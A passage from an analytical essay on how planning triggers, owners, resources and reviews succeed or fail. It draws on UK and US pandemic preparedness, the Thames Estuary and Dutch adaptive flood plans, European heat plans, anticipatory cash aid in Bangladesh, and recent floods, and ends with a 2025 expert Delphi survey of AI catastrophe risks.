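Former ministers argued that Yellowhammer had also helped, by bringing in about 15,000 extra staff whom the government could redeploy and by improving officials' knowledge of medical supply chains. In early 2019 a no-deal exit was weeks away, while nobody knew when a pandemic would come. A planner with limited attention, like the one in Maćkowiak and Wiederholt's model, could reasonably have moved staff from pandemic planning to no-deal planning. But Yellowhammer explains only part of the delay, and Hallett concluded that the pandemic programme would have missed its deadline anyway.

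### Crimson Contagion

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran a series of exercises called Crimson Contagion from January to August 2019. In the scenario, the virus was H7N9, a bird flu that had begun to spread steadily between people (City of Chicago, 2019). Tourists carried it out of China. By the time officials declared a pandemic, 47 days after the first outbreak, they expected 110 million Americans to fall ill, according to a *New York Times* investigation reported by HuffPost. The web page *Crimson Contagion* gives a projected toll of 7.7 million people in hospital and 586,000 dead.

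HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise Draft After-Action Report* (2019) described insufficient funding for a severe pandemic, confusion about which federal agency was responsible for what, and too little domestic manufacturing of protective equipment and drugs. All three problems also hampered the COVID-19 response a few months later.

The *New York Times* reported that the US administration did little about the exercise's lessons. This criticism is weaker than the one against the British government, which had more than three years to act. HHS drafted its report in October 2019, and doctors in Wuhan were treating the first known Covid-19 patients by December, which left too little time to build mask factories. It is more damaging that officials had known about some of the gaps for a decade. The national stockpile distributed about 85 million N95 respirator masks during the 2009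 pandemic, and the government never replaced most of them.

### The American playbook

The United States also had something closer to a response framework. After the US response to Ebola faltered at first in 2014, civil servants and political appointees at the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy for the president, spent 2016 writing a 69-page guide, as Diamond and Toosi (2020) reported in Politico. The *Playbook for Early Response to High-Consequence Emerging Infectious Disease Threats* divided an outbreak into stages and listed the questions for each stage, the agencies that should answer them, and the decisions to make. Unlike the British strategy, it covered more than influenza, and it listed new coronaviruses among the most worrying respiratory diseases.

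Its conditions for action inside the United States can be set against the dates of 2020.

| Condition in the playbook | When Covid-19 met it |
|---|---|
| A human case of a dangerous new disease anywhere | Around 31 December 2019, when the World Health Organization (WHO) learned of unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan |
| Several confirmed cases of a pathogen with pandemic potential anywhere | By 12 January 2020, when WHO reported 41 cases |
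| Efficient, sustained spread between people anywhere | Late January |
| More US cases than a state can handle | March |

At the second of these stages, labelled a "credible threat" in the playbook, officials should ask whether there is enough money and decide early whether to request more from Congress. The White House made its request on 24 February, about six weeks after 12 January. The Week's *The White House ignored a literal 'pandemic playbook'* reports Politico's assessment that officials following the playbook would also have been buying medical supplies in mid-January.

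Following the playbook would not have guaranteed any of this. Its triggers are early and fairly clear, but most lead to a decision that officials still have to make, often by committee. For example, they must "determine whether" to screen travellers. The playbook also states that it is no substitute for an operating plan. Following it could have brought the right people together in January to consider the right questions, without ensuring that they agreed on the answers.

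People dispute why the administration did not use the plan. Axios' *Road not taken* (2020) quotes a National Security Council official who called it "quite dated" and said that later biodefence policies had superseded it. Politico's reporters found that Trump's staff were briefed on it in 2017 but, as The Independent relays, never took it through the full approval process. Raw Story's *National Security Council gave Trump a 69-page pandemic plan three years ago* (2020) says the reporters could not tell whether officials had overlooked it or chosen another course. Replacing an old plan is reasonable if the new one specifies when to act. The official's defence would be convincing if the later policies had led to similar decisions in January, but the timing of the request to Congress suggests that they did not. Either way, the administration had never adopted the plan, so nobody there was responsible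 for applying it.

### What the UK Covid-19 Inquiry found

Hallett's Inquiry, which could compel people to give evidence, questioned 68 witnesses for its first report and disclosed more than 18,000 documents to the parties. Hallett concluded that the UK had "prepared for the wrong pandemic", and had not prepared well enough even for influenza. Officials virtually abandoned the 2011 strategy as soon as Covid-19 arrived. Public Health England had expected to test and trace a few hundred people in an outbreak of a dangerous new disease, and had no plan for mass testing. The Department of Health had put its study of quarantine in East Asia on hold to save staff time.

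The emphasis on influenza was easier to defend in 2019 than it is now. SARS and MERS, the two coronaviruses that had caused deadly outbreaks, had together killed fewer than 2,000 people, while the 1918 influenza pandemic had killed about 50 million. Hallett accepts that influenza deserved priority but objects that it crowded out everything else. Her argument is strongest for measures that work against many diseases. Contact tracers, laboratories, protective equipment and spare hospital beds would have been useful against a severe influenza as well as a coronavirus, just as American anti-terrorist measures might have helped against the tsunami at Fukushima.

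The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *About this module* sets out her ten recommendations. Several would fix the review stage that failed after Cygnus. She recommended that the UK's four governments hold a joint pandemic exercise at least every three years. After any emergency exercise, they should publish a report within three months and, within six, an action plan that states which body will take each step. She also recommended that teams from outside government challenge official advice and that a new independent body assess the country's preparedness.

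All four governments replied by the Inquiry's deadline of January 2025, and the UK government committed in its reply to holding a national pandemic exercise that year. It now reports its progress on a dashboard. This is an improvement on a confidential tracker, but readers will still need to know what "complete" means for each entry.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's second report, published in November 2025, dealt with political decisions during the pandemic. Hallett called the response "too little, too late" and described February 2020 as a lost month. She relied on modelling which suggested that a lockdown on 16 March 2020, a week before the actual one, would have cut deaths in England's first wave by 48 per cent, or about 23,000. The estimate covers only that wave, and some of the people it counts as saved might have caught the virus later, though probably after treatment had improved. The report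 also suggests that earlier and milder restrictions might have made the lockdown shorter or even unnecessary. The inquiry has since published a third report, on healthcare.

### Warnings that came to nothing

Besides being open to hindsight bias, Hallett's Inquiry selected its case by outcome, as the inquiries into Fukushima did. It started from a disaster, so it did not count warnings of disasters that never happened.

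Before Covid-19, governments had prepared for pandemics that turned out milder than feared or never came. In July 2009 the British government told its health service to plan for as many as 65,000 deaths from swine flu in the worst case. The official count was 457. Deirdre Hine's independent review, published in 2010, put the cost of preparing and responding at about £1.2 billion. In the United States in 1976, an outbreak of a different swine flu at an army base led the government to vaccinate more than 40 million people against a pandemic that never came. The government stopped the programme when some of those vaccinated developed a rare paralysing illness. Both episodes were part of the record officials had in 2019 when they had to judge how seriously to take the next warning.

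UK officials moved staff from pandemic planning to Operation Yellowhammer, the government's preparations for a no-deal Brexit. The no-deal exit did not happen. If it had, and there had been no pandemic, an inquiry might instead have questioned why some officials were still planning for influenza in 2019.

Collections of disasters have the same gap. In *Warnings* (2017), Richard Clarke, a former White House counter-terrorism chief, and R. P. Eddy describe experts who correctly predicted catastrophes, including the flooding of New Orleans, the Fukushima accident and the 2008 financial crisis. They use these cases to identify signs that a warning deserves attention, such as an expert who reasons from data and a danger that has never happened before. The signs are plausible, but Clarke and Eddy found them by studying people who had been right. One of their experts, the bank analyst Meredith Whitney,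 also predicted in 2010 that dozens of American cities and counties would soon default on their debts, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars, but they did not.

An inquiry into disasters cannot show on its own whether ignoring warnings leads to disaster, because researchers also need to know how often officials ignored warnings in comparable cases that ended well. If officials had ignored a warning in nine out of ten cases of both kinds, knowing that they ignored one would not help us predict which cases would end badly. Clarke and Eddy do better in the second half of their book, where they apply their signs to warnings that nobody could yet check, including Laurie Garrett's about pandemics and Eliezer Yudkowsky's about AI. Their list will become a fair test if readers record how every warning turns out, including those that prove wrong.

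The British government can still be faulted over Cygnus, however many other warnings were false. Its own evaluators had told it in writing that its plans were inadequate, and it had agreed, but it did not finish work it had itself judged necessary. Selection by outcome matters more for general claims, such as that disasters usually result from ignored warnings or that more exercises would prevent them. After-action reports are little help in testing those claims. The National Academies point out that the United States has no standard way of writing them, and that worries about legal liability and politics discourage candour.

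### Did better-prepared countries lose fewer people?

Comparing countries avoids this problem because it includes those that did well. In October 2019, just before the pandemic, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the first Global Health Security Index. Researchers used public information to answer 140 questions about each of 195 countries, on subjects such as laboratories, emergency plans and access to healthcare, and converted the answers into a score out of 100. The United States came first with 83.5 and the United Kingdom second with 77.9. Both then had some of the highest COVID-19 death rates among rich countries.

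Early studies found the same pattern beyond these two places. Abbey and colleagues (2020) reported in *PLOS ONE* that the index did not predict how well the OECD's mostly rich members responded. *Rethinking pandemic preparation* (Aitken and colleagues, 2020) found that countries with higher scores had reported more cases and deaths.

That result may be misleading because countries with high scores tend to be rich. Rich countries tend to have older populations, and Covid-19 was far more dangerous to old people. They also count deaths more completely. The invented figures below show how much this can matter. In the first country, 20 per cent of people are over 65, compared with 4 per cent in the second. The expected deaths assume that both countries have 1,000 deaths per 100,000 people over 65 and 50 per 100,000 people below that age.

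| | Older, better-prepared country | Younger, less-prepared country |
|---|---|---|
| Reported deaths per 100,000 people | 180 | 30 |
| Share of deaths that officials record | 90% | 25% |
| Actual deaths per 100,000 | 200 | 120 |
| Expected deaths per 100,000, given the age structure | 240 | 88 |
| Actual deaths divided by expected deaths | 0.83 | 1.36 |

The better-prepared country did six times worse on reported deaths. Correcting for unreported deaths narrows the gap but does not close it. After also adjusting for age, the better-prepared country did better than expected and the other did worse than expected.

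Ledesma and colleagues (2023) made these two corrections with real data in *BMJ Global Health*. They used estimates of excess deaths (deaths above the number in normal years) instead of reported deaths. They then divided each country's total by the number expected from its age structure, and also adjusted for income. After these changes, countries with higher index scores had lower mortality. The link held for most parts of the index, including prevention, detection and response.

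The result depends heavily on the death estimates. Many poor countries do not register most deaths, so researchers have to use models to estimate excess deaths. Ledesma and colleagues used estimates from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, a research centre in Seattle. When they used estimates from WHO and *The Economist* instead, which in their view lean more on reported Covid-19 deaths, the link disappeared. They have a good reason to prefer the first set, since they wanted to correct for under-reporting. But modellers have to infer missing deaths from other facts about a country. If they assume that weak health systems mean more deaths, some of the link between preparedness and survival may come from that assumption. It also matters that several of the index's authors worked on the study.

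A 2022 *Lancet* study by the COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators had found no such link. It covered 177 countries up to September 2021. After adjusting for factors such as age, income and altitude, the researchers found no meaningful association between preparedness scores and either how many people caught the virus or what share of those infected died.

Countries where more people trusted the government, or trusted one another, had fewer infections. If the relationship were causal, raising every country at least to Denmark's level of trust in government would have reduced infections worldwide by about 13 per cent, and doing the same for trust between people would have reduced them by about 40 per cent. Nobody can say whether it is causal, because trusting countries also tend to have less corruption and other advantages that are hard to separate from trust. Still, a causal link is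 plausible, since isolation and distancing work only if people comply. The Cygnus evaluators had noticed that participants made decisions on untested assumptions about how the public would react.

The early studies are therefore poor evidence that preparation was useless, and the later one is suggestive evidence that it helped. An index built from public documents can record what a country has, but not whether its leaders will use it. Switzerland, for example, would have scored well for its plan to wind up Credit Suisse, but the authorities chose not to use that plan in 2023.

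### Since Covid-19

The UK government held its promised exercise, Pegasus, in stages from September to November 2025, simulating an outbreak of a new enterovirus instead of influenza. It began with the emergence of the disease, so participants had to consider containment, which Cygnus had skipped. Whether the government meets Hallett's timetable is a better test of the exercise than its size. The timetable calls for a public report within three months and a plan with named owners within six.

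Amendments to the International Health Regulations, the treaty under which countries report outbreaks to WHO, came into force in September 2025. They create a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency". WHO's director-general can declare one when a disease is spreading, or is likely to spread, to many countries, threatens to overwhelm their health systems and cause serious disruption, and requires a coordinated response. The United States rejected the amendments.

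In May 2025 WHO's member states also adopted a Pandemic Agreement. Its most concrete promise is that participating manufacturers will give WHO access to a target of 20 per cent of the vaccines, drugs and tests they make during a pandemic, at least half of it as a donation. The agreement leaves the details to an annex on sharing virus samples and the benefits that come from them. Countries that supply samples want guaranteed benefits in return, while countries with large drug industries worry about deterring research. The member states adopted the agreement without the annex and gave negotiators until May 2026 to produce it. Countries cannot sign the agreement until the annex is adopted, and sixty must then ratify it before it takes effect.

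| Part | UK influenza planning before 2020 | The US playbook | The new international rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Phases designed for influenza | Early and fairly clear | A pandemic emergency, declared by WHO |
| Pre-planned action | Antiviral drugs and a draft law, but no mass testing | Questions and decisions | Sharing of samples and vaccines, subject to the annex |
| Owner | A board that did not meet for a year | Committees, under an administration that never adopted the plan | WHO and its members, without the United States |
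| Resources | Stockpiles, but hospitals that were full every winter | A prompt to ask Congress for money | A target of 20 per cent of output, and a smaller WHO budget |
| Review | 22 lessons, eight of them finished by June 2020 | Regular exercises, on paper | Regular meetings of member states |

Health officials often describe a cycle of panic and neglect, in which governments spend heavily after an outbreak and then lose interest. The response to Ebola fits this pattern. Congress approved $5.4 billion in emergency funding, some of which went to the HHS office that later ran Crimson Contagion, according to Pulse Uganda's *Before virus outbreak a cascade of warnings went unheeded*. By 2019, that office was reporting that funding for a severe pandemic was lacking.

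Since Covid-19, funding for preparedness has again been harder to sustain than rules. In 2022 WHO and the World Bank estimated that poorer countries needed another $10.5 billion a year from abroad to prepare. The Pandemic Fund, set up that year to help them, awarded $885 million in its first two rounds of grants. WHO's members approved a budget of $4.2 billion for 2026 and 2027, about a fifth less than its staff had first proposed. The United States, long WHO's largest contributor, left the organisation in January 2026. In August 2025 HHS began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million, although mRNA technology had produced some of the first Covid-19 vaccines. The British government put its purpose-built Covid-19 testing laboratory at Leamington Spa up for sale in 2023, a year before Hallett recommended keeping the building blocks of the testing system.

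Some cuts are to be expected, since emergency spending ought to fall when an emergency ends, and a laboratory that can run hundreds of thousands of tests a day is expensive to keep idle. The American government left WHO and dropped the mRNA projects because it disagreed with them, not because it had forgotten the threat, so another reminder would not change its position. The cycle has recurred in funding but only partly in law and planning. Nine years passed between Cygnus and Pegasus, but the next national exercise will come by 2028 if the British government keeps to Hallett's recommendation.

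## What evaluations of climate plans and early-action schemes show

Climate planners can use tide gauges to track sea-level rise, while there is no comparable way to measure how close the next pandemic is. They have used this advantage to develop methods for changing a plan as new measurements come in. Some climate dangers, such as heat waves and river floods, also recur often enough for researchers to compare outcomes with and without a plan.

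### Adaptive pathways

Sea defences designed for a single forecast will be too large if the sea rises more slowly than expected and too small if it rises faster. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) describes how to plan a series of measures instead and move from one to the next as conditions change. It illustrates the method with the IJsselmeer, a lake that supplies fresh water to large parts of the Netherlands in dry periods.

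Planners first define success in measurable terms. For the lake, that meant no floods and a water shortage no more than about once in ten years, for the next hundred years. They then work out when the existing arrangements would fall short under different scenarios for climate, population and farming. Next they list possible measures and estimate when each would stop being enough. Haasnoot and colleagues call that point an adaptation tipping point and its date the measure's "sell-by date", which only has to be roughly right.

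| Measure for the lake | Enough until about | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| Manage the water level more flexibly | 2030–2040 | Little or none |
| Raise the spring level by 0.1 m, using existing structures | 2050–2060 | Little or none |
| Use water more efficiently in the surrounding regions | 2050–2070 | Low |
| Raise the spring level by 0.6 m and adapt the structures | 2070–2090 | Low |
| Raise the spring level by 1.1 m and adapt the structures | After 2100 | Moderate |
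| Switch to crops that tolerate salt or drought | After 2100 | Moderate |

The planners then join the measures into sequences, or pathways, and draw them like a metro map. Each line ends where a measure stops working, and planners can switch to another line before then. Some pathways make little sense, such as starting with the largest rise in the lake's level before anyone knows whether it is necessary. People with different values will also prefer different pathways. Those who trust government may want to control the lake's level, while environmentalists may want to change what farmers grow. But they could all accept starting with more efficient water use, even if they disagree about what should follow.

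Finally, the planners decide what to do now, how to keep later measures possible, and what to monitor. For example, the government could restrict building outside the dikes today so that it can still raise the lake in 2080. The planners choose signposts, which are measurements to follow, and set a trigger for each one. Sea level and the area of farmland are good signposts because they change gradually. Peak river flows are a poor signpost because they vary so much from year to year that a real trend can go undetected for a long time.

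The date when a measure fails depends heavily on how planners define success. Haasnoot and colleagues first estimated that existing arrangements for the lake would last about 30 years, but newer model runs suggested about 50 if people accepted a shortage once in ten years. They also observed that policymakers sometimes keep their targets vague, so nobody can say when a measure has failed. Their case only illustrates the method, and to show that it leads to better results, researchers would need to spend several decades comparing the lake with a similar place that had a different kind of plan.

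### How early to set the trigger

A measure that takes years to build has to begin well before its predecessor stops working. If the danger grows at a steady rate, the rule is

trigger = limit − rate of change × lead time

Suppose that a town's defences fail once the sea has risen 50 cm, and that a barrier takes 15 years to build. If the sea rises 1 cm a year, the town must decide at 50 − 1 × 15 = 35 cm. At 2 cm a year it must decide at 50 − 2 × 15 = 20 cm. (The world's seas are rising at roughly 4 mm a year, so both rates are high.)

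This rule uses the average rate of sea-level rise over the years of building, which nobody knows when the town has to decide. If the town decides at 35 cm and the rise then speeds up to 2 cm a year, the water will reach the limit in seven and a half years, when the barrier is only half finished. If the town discovers at 30 cm that the sea is already rising 2 cm a year, it has ten years left to build a barrier that takes fifteen.

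Infrequent checks also delay the response. If officials check the gauge only every five years, the sea may pass the trigger level just after a check, so they should add five years to the lead time.

| Time needed | Decide at, if the sea rises 1 cm a year | Decide at, if it rises 2 cm a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years to build | 40 cm | 30 cm |
| 15 years to build | 35 cm | 20 cm |
| 15 years to build, with checks every 5 years | 30 cm | 10 cm |
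| 30 years to argue, design and build | 20 cm | Before the rise begins |

The last row is realistic, since a flood in 1953 persuaded the British government that London needed a barrier, and the Thames Barrier began operating in 1982. Planners can shorten the delay by buying land, drawing up designs and obtaining permission early. In the example, cutting the building time from 15 years to 10 lets the town wait until 40 cm at the slower rate, which gives it five more years to find out whether it needs the barrier. The same arithmetic applies to anything that grows while people prepare for it, including fast-moving AI capability.

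### The Thames Estuary

The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, published its Thames Estuary 2100 plan in 2012. The plan covers 1.42 million people and £321 billion of residential property, according to the agency's *Taking an adaptive approach*. Every five years, officials check ten indicators, including sea level, river flows, the condition of the flood defences and the number of people on the floodplain. They review the whole plan every ten years.

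Wear will probably limit the Thames Barrier before the sea rises high enough to overtop it. As the sea rises, the barrier has to close for more tides, and the Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* explains that frequent closures leave too little time for maintenance. Engineers want closures to average no more than 50 a year. By the time of the agency's ten-year monitoring review, *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), the barrier had closed nearly 200 times, about a quarter of them in the wet winter of 2013–14. With higher river walls upstream, London could leave the barrier open for more of the ordinary high tides and save it for dangerous ones.

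The review found that sea-level rise had accelerated over recent decades and that defences were deteriorating faster. The University of Southampton's *Thames Estuary report highlights changes over decade* (2021) gives a possible rise of 1.15 metres by 2100 under the higher official scenario. Officials also had a better model of future closures. When they revised the plan in 2023, they brought the deadline for raising the upstream walls forward from 2065 to 2050. In New Orleans, by contrast, officials had repeatedly postponed the deadline for the levees.

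For the barrier itself, the Environment Agency's *What needs to be done across the estuary* sets deadlines of 2025 for a roadmap to the decision, 2030 for a review of the options, 2040 for the choice and 2070 for having a long-term solution in place, leaving 30 years for building after the choice. It is easier to hold officials to a date than to a number of centimetres of sea-level rise, but the dates become outdated if the rise accelerates, so the plan depends on the reviews continuing. They have continued so far, and in August 2026 the agency added a summary of the 15-year monitoring review to its *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* (2023) page.

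London has shown that a review can change a deadline years ahead of the danger, but it is not yet clear that people will pay when the deadline comes. Many owners are responsible for the river walls, and the Environment Agency's partners complained that they did not know who had to do what. The agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* says the revised plan makes somebody responsible for each outcome, though the partners still had to agree on how to achieve the outcomes.

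### Heat plans

A heat wave in August 2003 killed about 15,000 people in France, many of them old and living alone. The government responded with a national plan, and a warning system began operating on 1 June 2004. In *France's heat health watch warning system*, Pascal, Laaidi and colleagues describe setting its triggers at temperatures where they expected deaths to rise by more than half in Paris, Lyon, Marseille and Lille, and to more than double in the smallest cities. The system aims to give three days' notice. The prefect, who represents the state in each département, declares the alert. Local staff then visit isolated people, while broadcasters repeat advice on keeping cool.

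The plan's first severe test was the heat wave of 11 to 28 July 2006. In *Has the impact of heat waves on mortality changed in France*, Fouillet, Rey and colleagues (2008) estimated how many people would have died if heat had still been as dangerous as before the plan, using a statistical model of temperatures and deaths in the summers from 1975 to 2003. To check the model, they fitted an earlier version to the years up to 1999, and it accurately predicted deaths in the next four summers, including 2003.

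| 11–28 July 2006 | Excess deaths expected | Excess deaths observed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ages | 6,452 | 2,065 | 4,388 |
| Aged 75 and over | 5,080 | 1,254 | 3,825 |

The 95 per cent confidence interval for the total difference runs from 3,855 to 4,920, so chance is not a plausible explanation, but a fault in the model might be. In 2004 and 2005 the model predicted 2 to 8 per cent too many deaths even in ordinary weather. It predicted about 30,000 deaths for July 2006, so an error of that size would account for between 600 and 2,400 of the difference. But the model was nearly right for June, August and September 2006, which suggests that how people coped with extreme heat had changed.

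Fouillet and colleagues could not say how much the plan had contributed. The French had also lived through the 2003 heatwave, and many would have checked on elderly neighbours without official instruction. Comparisons between cities help a little. De' Donato and colleagues (2015), in *Changes in the Effect of Heat on Mortality*, compared nine European cities and found that deaths from heat had fallen in Paris and Rome, which had adopted plans, but also in Athens, which had not. Budapest and Valencia had plans and saw no significant fall.

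In *The effectiveness of heat prevention plans in reducing heat-related mortality across Europe*, Urban, Huber and colleagues (2025) analysed daily deaths in 102 places in 14 countries between 1990 and 2019. Because the plans began in different years, the researchers could look for a change at the start of each plan while allowing for the long-term trend in each region. They estimated that the plans reduced deaths from extreme heat by 25.2 per cent, or about 14,550 deaths in all.

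Many countries adopted a plan just after the deadly summer of 2003, and almost any later year would look better. When Urban and colleagues left that summer out, the reduction fell to 15.2 per cent, with a confidence interval from 4.1 to 23.7. The smaller figure is probably safer to use, and it still means that roughly one in seven of these deaths could have been avoided fairly cheaply.

Fuller plans did not clearly do better than minimal ones. On paper, Britain and Portugal had measures of every kind, while Sweden, Finland, Poland and Czechia had little beyond an alert, but the difference in effect between classes of plan could easily be due to chance. The warning itself may account for most of the benefit. Local officials may also not have carried out much of the fuller national plans, which Urban and colleagues could not check. However, two American studies of official heat alerts that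 Urban and colleagues cite were inconclusive about whether warnings alone help.

Heat has continued to kill people in France, with more than 4,000 excess deaths in heat waves between 2015 and 2018, according to Santé publique France's *Heat- and cold-related deaths in 18 French cities*. Mathilde Pascal, interviewed in Santé publique France's *Changes in the characteristics of heat waves*, points out that heat waves now come as early as the beginning of June and as late as September, when people are at school or work. But the original warning season ended on 31 August, and the original plan concentrated on old and isolated people.

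### Paying people before a flood

Relief usually arrives after a disaster, when families have already sold their animals or stopped eating properly. Some aid agencies now agree beforehand on which forecast will release money, who will receive it and where it will come from. The World Food Programme, a UN agency, tried this along the Jamuna River in Bangladesh in July 2020, and Pople, Hill and colleagues (2026) evaluated the results in *The Importance of Being Early*.

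The scheme had two triggers. The first was a forecast, ten days ahead, of a more than 50% chance that the river's flow would exceed a level it reaches about once in five years. This trigger was met on 4 July, and staff began telephoning families on existing lists of poor households to check their details. The second was a forecast, five days ahead, that the water would rise 0.85 metres above the official danger level. It was met on 11 July and committed the agency to paying. Having two triggers let staff start preparing on weaker evidence than they needed to spend the money.

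The agency sent 23,434 households 4,500 taka each, enough for about two weeks' food. More than half of the payments went out on 14 July, ahead of a peak forecast for the 17th, although some did not go out until the 30th. In the previous year's flood, similar payments arrived 100 days after the peak.

Pople and colleagues compared families who received money with families the agency could not pay because they lacked a working account with bKash, the only mobile-payment company it had contracted with. The comparison group was therefore not randomly chosen. Nearly everyone in both groups had some kind of digital wallet, and the groups were similar in most of the ways the researchers could check, but the researchers could not compare income or wealth before the flood. A family that keeps its account in order may also be better at preparing for floods.

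Three months later, children in the families that received money were 5 per cent more likely to have eaten at least three meals the day before, and adults reported 18.7 per cent higher satisfaction with life. In a second survey, these families were 62 per cent less likely to recall going a whole day without food during the flood. They were also more likely to have moved people and livestock to safety. The money may not explain all of that difference, because families could also take an unexpected payment in flood season as a warning.

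All these results compare early money with no money, so they cannot show how much better it is to pay early than late. In the abstract of an earlier version, *The importance of being early*, Pople, Hill and colleagues claimed that acting even one day sooner near the peak made people better off, but the abstract of the 2026 version omits this. A trial could measure the effect of timing by paying one randomly chosen group before a flood and another the same amount afterwards. There is still little evidence on the timing of aid. Pople and colleagues cite a review of 900 studies of humanitarian programmes that found only eight evaluations of the impact of emergency response.

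| Part | Thames Estuary 2100 | The French heat plan | Bangladesh, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Dates, recalculated from ten indicators | Forecast temperatures tied to expected deaths | River forecasts ten and five days ahead |
| Pre-planned action | Higher river walls, with the choice of a new barrier left open | Visits, plans for care homes, public advice | Cash by mobile phone |
| Owner | The Environment Agency for the barrier, many others for the walls | The prefect | The World Food Programme |
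| Resources | Funding for a new barrier still to be found | Local health and social services | A UN emergency fund, committed in advance |
| Review | Every five and ten years | Every year | An outside evaluation of the pilot |

### False alarms

An early trigger produces more false alarms than a late one. In Bangladesh this matters little, because money given to a very poor family does some good even if there is no flood. But an order to take shelter gives people nothing if the danger does not come, and may make them less willing to obey the next one.

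American tornado warnings are the best place to study this effect because there are thousands of them, and about three in four are false. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different shares of false warnings. They found that, other things being equal, an increase of one standard deviation in an area's share of false warnings raised expected deaths by 12 to 29 per cent and expected injuries by 14 to 32 per cent.

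However, JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States for *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019) and found that the true share of false alarms in people's county did not predict whether they said they took shelter. Respondents also thought warnings were more accurate than they were. People's reports of what they did in a tornado are weaker evidence than death counts, but areas with many false alarms may differ in ways that Simmons and Sutter could not measure, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

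If false alarms make later warnings less useful, the C/L rule sets the threshold for acting too low when it counts only their immediate cost. Simmons and Sutter found that false alarms increased deaths by about as much as longer notice reduced them. Forecasters therefore needed better forecasts to reduce casualties, because issuing warnings more readily was not enough.

### Forecasts that did not lead to action

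In the Valencia floods of 29 October 2024, the late public alert was a bigger problem than poor forecasting. Spain's weather agency issued its highest warning for heavy rain in parts of the province at about half past seven in the morning. The University of Valencia had cancelled that day's classes because of the forecast. The regional government sent its alert to mobile phones at 20:11, more than twelve hours after the agency's warning, when water had already swept through several towns. More than 220 people died in the region.

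The two levels of government blamed each other. The region had the power to send the alert, but its leaders said that national agencies had not told them how fast the water was rising. Their complaint was justified for the Poyo ravine, which flooded some of the worst-hit towns. The river authority sent no message about it for about two and a half hours that afternoon, while the flow increased enormously. A mayor also cannot tell from a rain forecast which streets will flood, and some of the flooded towns had hardly any rain themselves. But the weather warning was clear enough to justify a simple first step, such as telling people to stay at home. No rule tied that step to the warning, so officials had to decide during the emergency whether conditions were bad enough, and they decided too late.

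In central Texas, the missing part was mainly resources. The National Weather Service issued a flood watch on the afternoon of 3 July 2025 and a flash-flood warning for Kerr County at 1:14 the next morning. Most people near the Guadalupe River were asleep, and the county had no sirens along it. Local officials had applied years earlier for grants for a flood-warning system, without success. More than 130 people died across the region. Nobody died downstream in the small town of Comfort, which had sirens, but the water also reached it hours later, giving people time to hear the news.

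Both cases, like the inquiries into Fukushima and Covid-19, start from a disaster, but they show that a good forecast triggers action only when somebody is required to act on it and has the means to do so.

Britain's official climate adviser, the Climate Change Committee, sees similar gaps across the country's preparations. In its April 2025 progress report, it judged adaptation to be too slow, stalled or heading in the wrong direction, and did not rate delivery as good for any of the outcomes it assessed. It found that the government's 2023 national adaptation programme had changed little in practice. In October 2025 the committee advised ministers to prepare for at least 2°C of global warming by 2050 and to set clear long-term objectives with targets. Unlike the Thames plan, most British adaptation still has no stated limit from which planners can work back to the date when a decision is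 needed.

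## Surveys and forecasts on whether an AI catastrophe is foreseeable

Banks fail, epidemics break out and rivers flood often enough for researchers to count the cases. No AI catastrophe has happened, so estimates of the danger rest on the judgement of experts and forecasters. Lessons from the other fields apply to AI only to the extent that an AI catastrophe is probable, severe and visible, and well-informed people disagree about all three.

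### The Delphi study

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. It ran three rounds between September and November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three. The researchers recruited experts by emailing people from a database of authors and conference attendees, asking participants to nominate colleagues, approaching professional networks and letting people apply through a public form. Participants needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk.

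The study covered 24 areas of risk, from biased decisions to weapons. Participants estimated severity only in areas they said they knew about, so the number of experts per area ranged from 34 to 163. For each area, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm according to how likely they thought each was by late 2030. They did this once assuming that companies and governments would take no further AI-specific precautions, and once assuming that they would take "pragmatic and cost-effective" ones.

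The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, a financial loss of at least $100 billion, or a comparable harm of another kind, such as the worldwide collapse of democracy. The panel's average estimate of the probability of a catastrophe without further precautions was at least 10 per cent in 18 of the 24 areas. The table shows the five areas that the panel rated most severe overall.

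| Risk area | Chance of catastrophe without new precautions (95% confidence interval) | With pragmatic precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| People using AI for weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| Competition that leads developers or states to release unsafe systems | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
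| False information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

The first two areas overlap, and one disaster could count in several areas, so adding the rows would not give the chance of at least one catastrophe. The panel also did not treat catastrophe as the most likely result. Its highest average severity rating was 3.49 out of 5, where level 3 includes up to 99 deaths and level 4 up to a million.

### How much the 10 per cent figure can support

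The definition of "catastrophic" covers very unequal events. A financial loss of $100 billion, about what Hurricane Katrina cost, puts an AI risk in the same category as a million deaths. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion but raised it because some of the risks already cost more than that each year. One participant doubted that pragmatic measures could keep losses from biased AI decisions much below $20 billion a year, which would add up to $100 billion over five years without any single disaster. Another asked whether to count all the harm or only the harm beyond what would have happened without AI. The averages do not show how much of the 21 per cent for weapons and cyberattacks refers to mass death and how much to financial loss.

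The figures are also means, which a few very worried people can raise. If eight out of ten experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 2 per cent and the other two at 60 per cent, the mean is 13.6 per cent, although most of them think it very unlikely. This matters here because Saeri and colleagues found that participants disagreed most about the probability of the worst outcomes.

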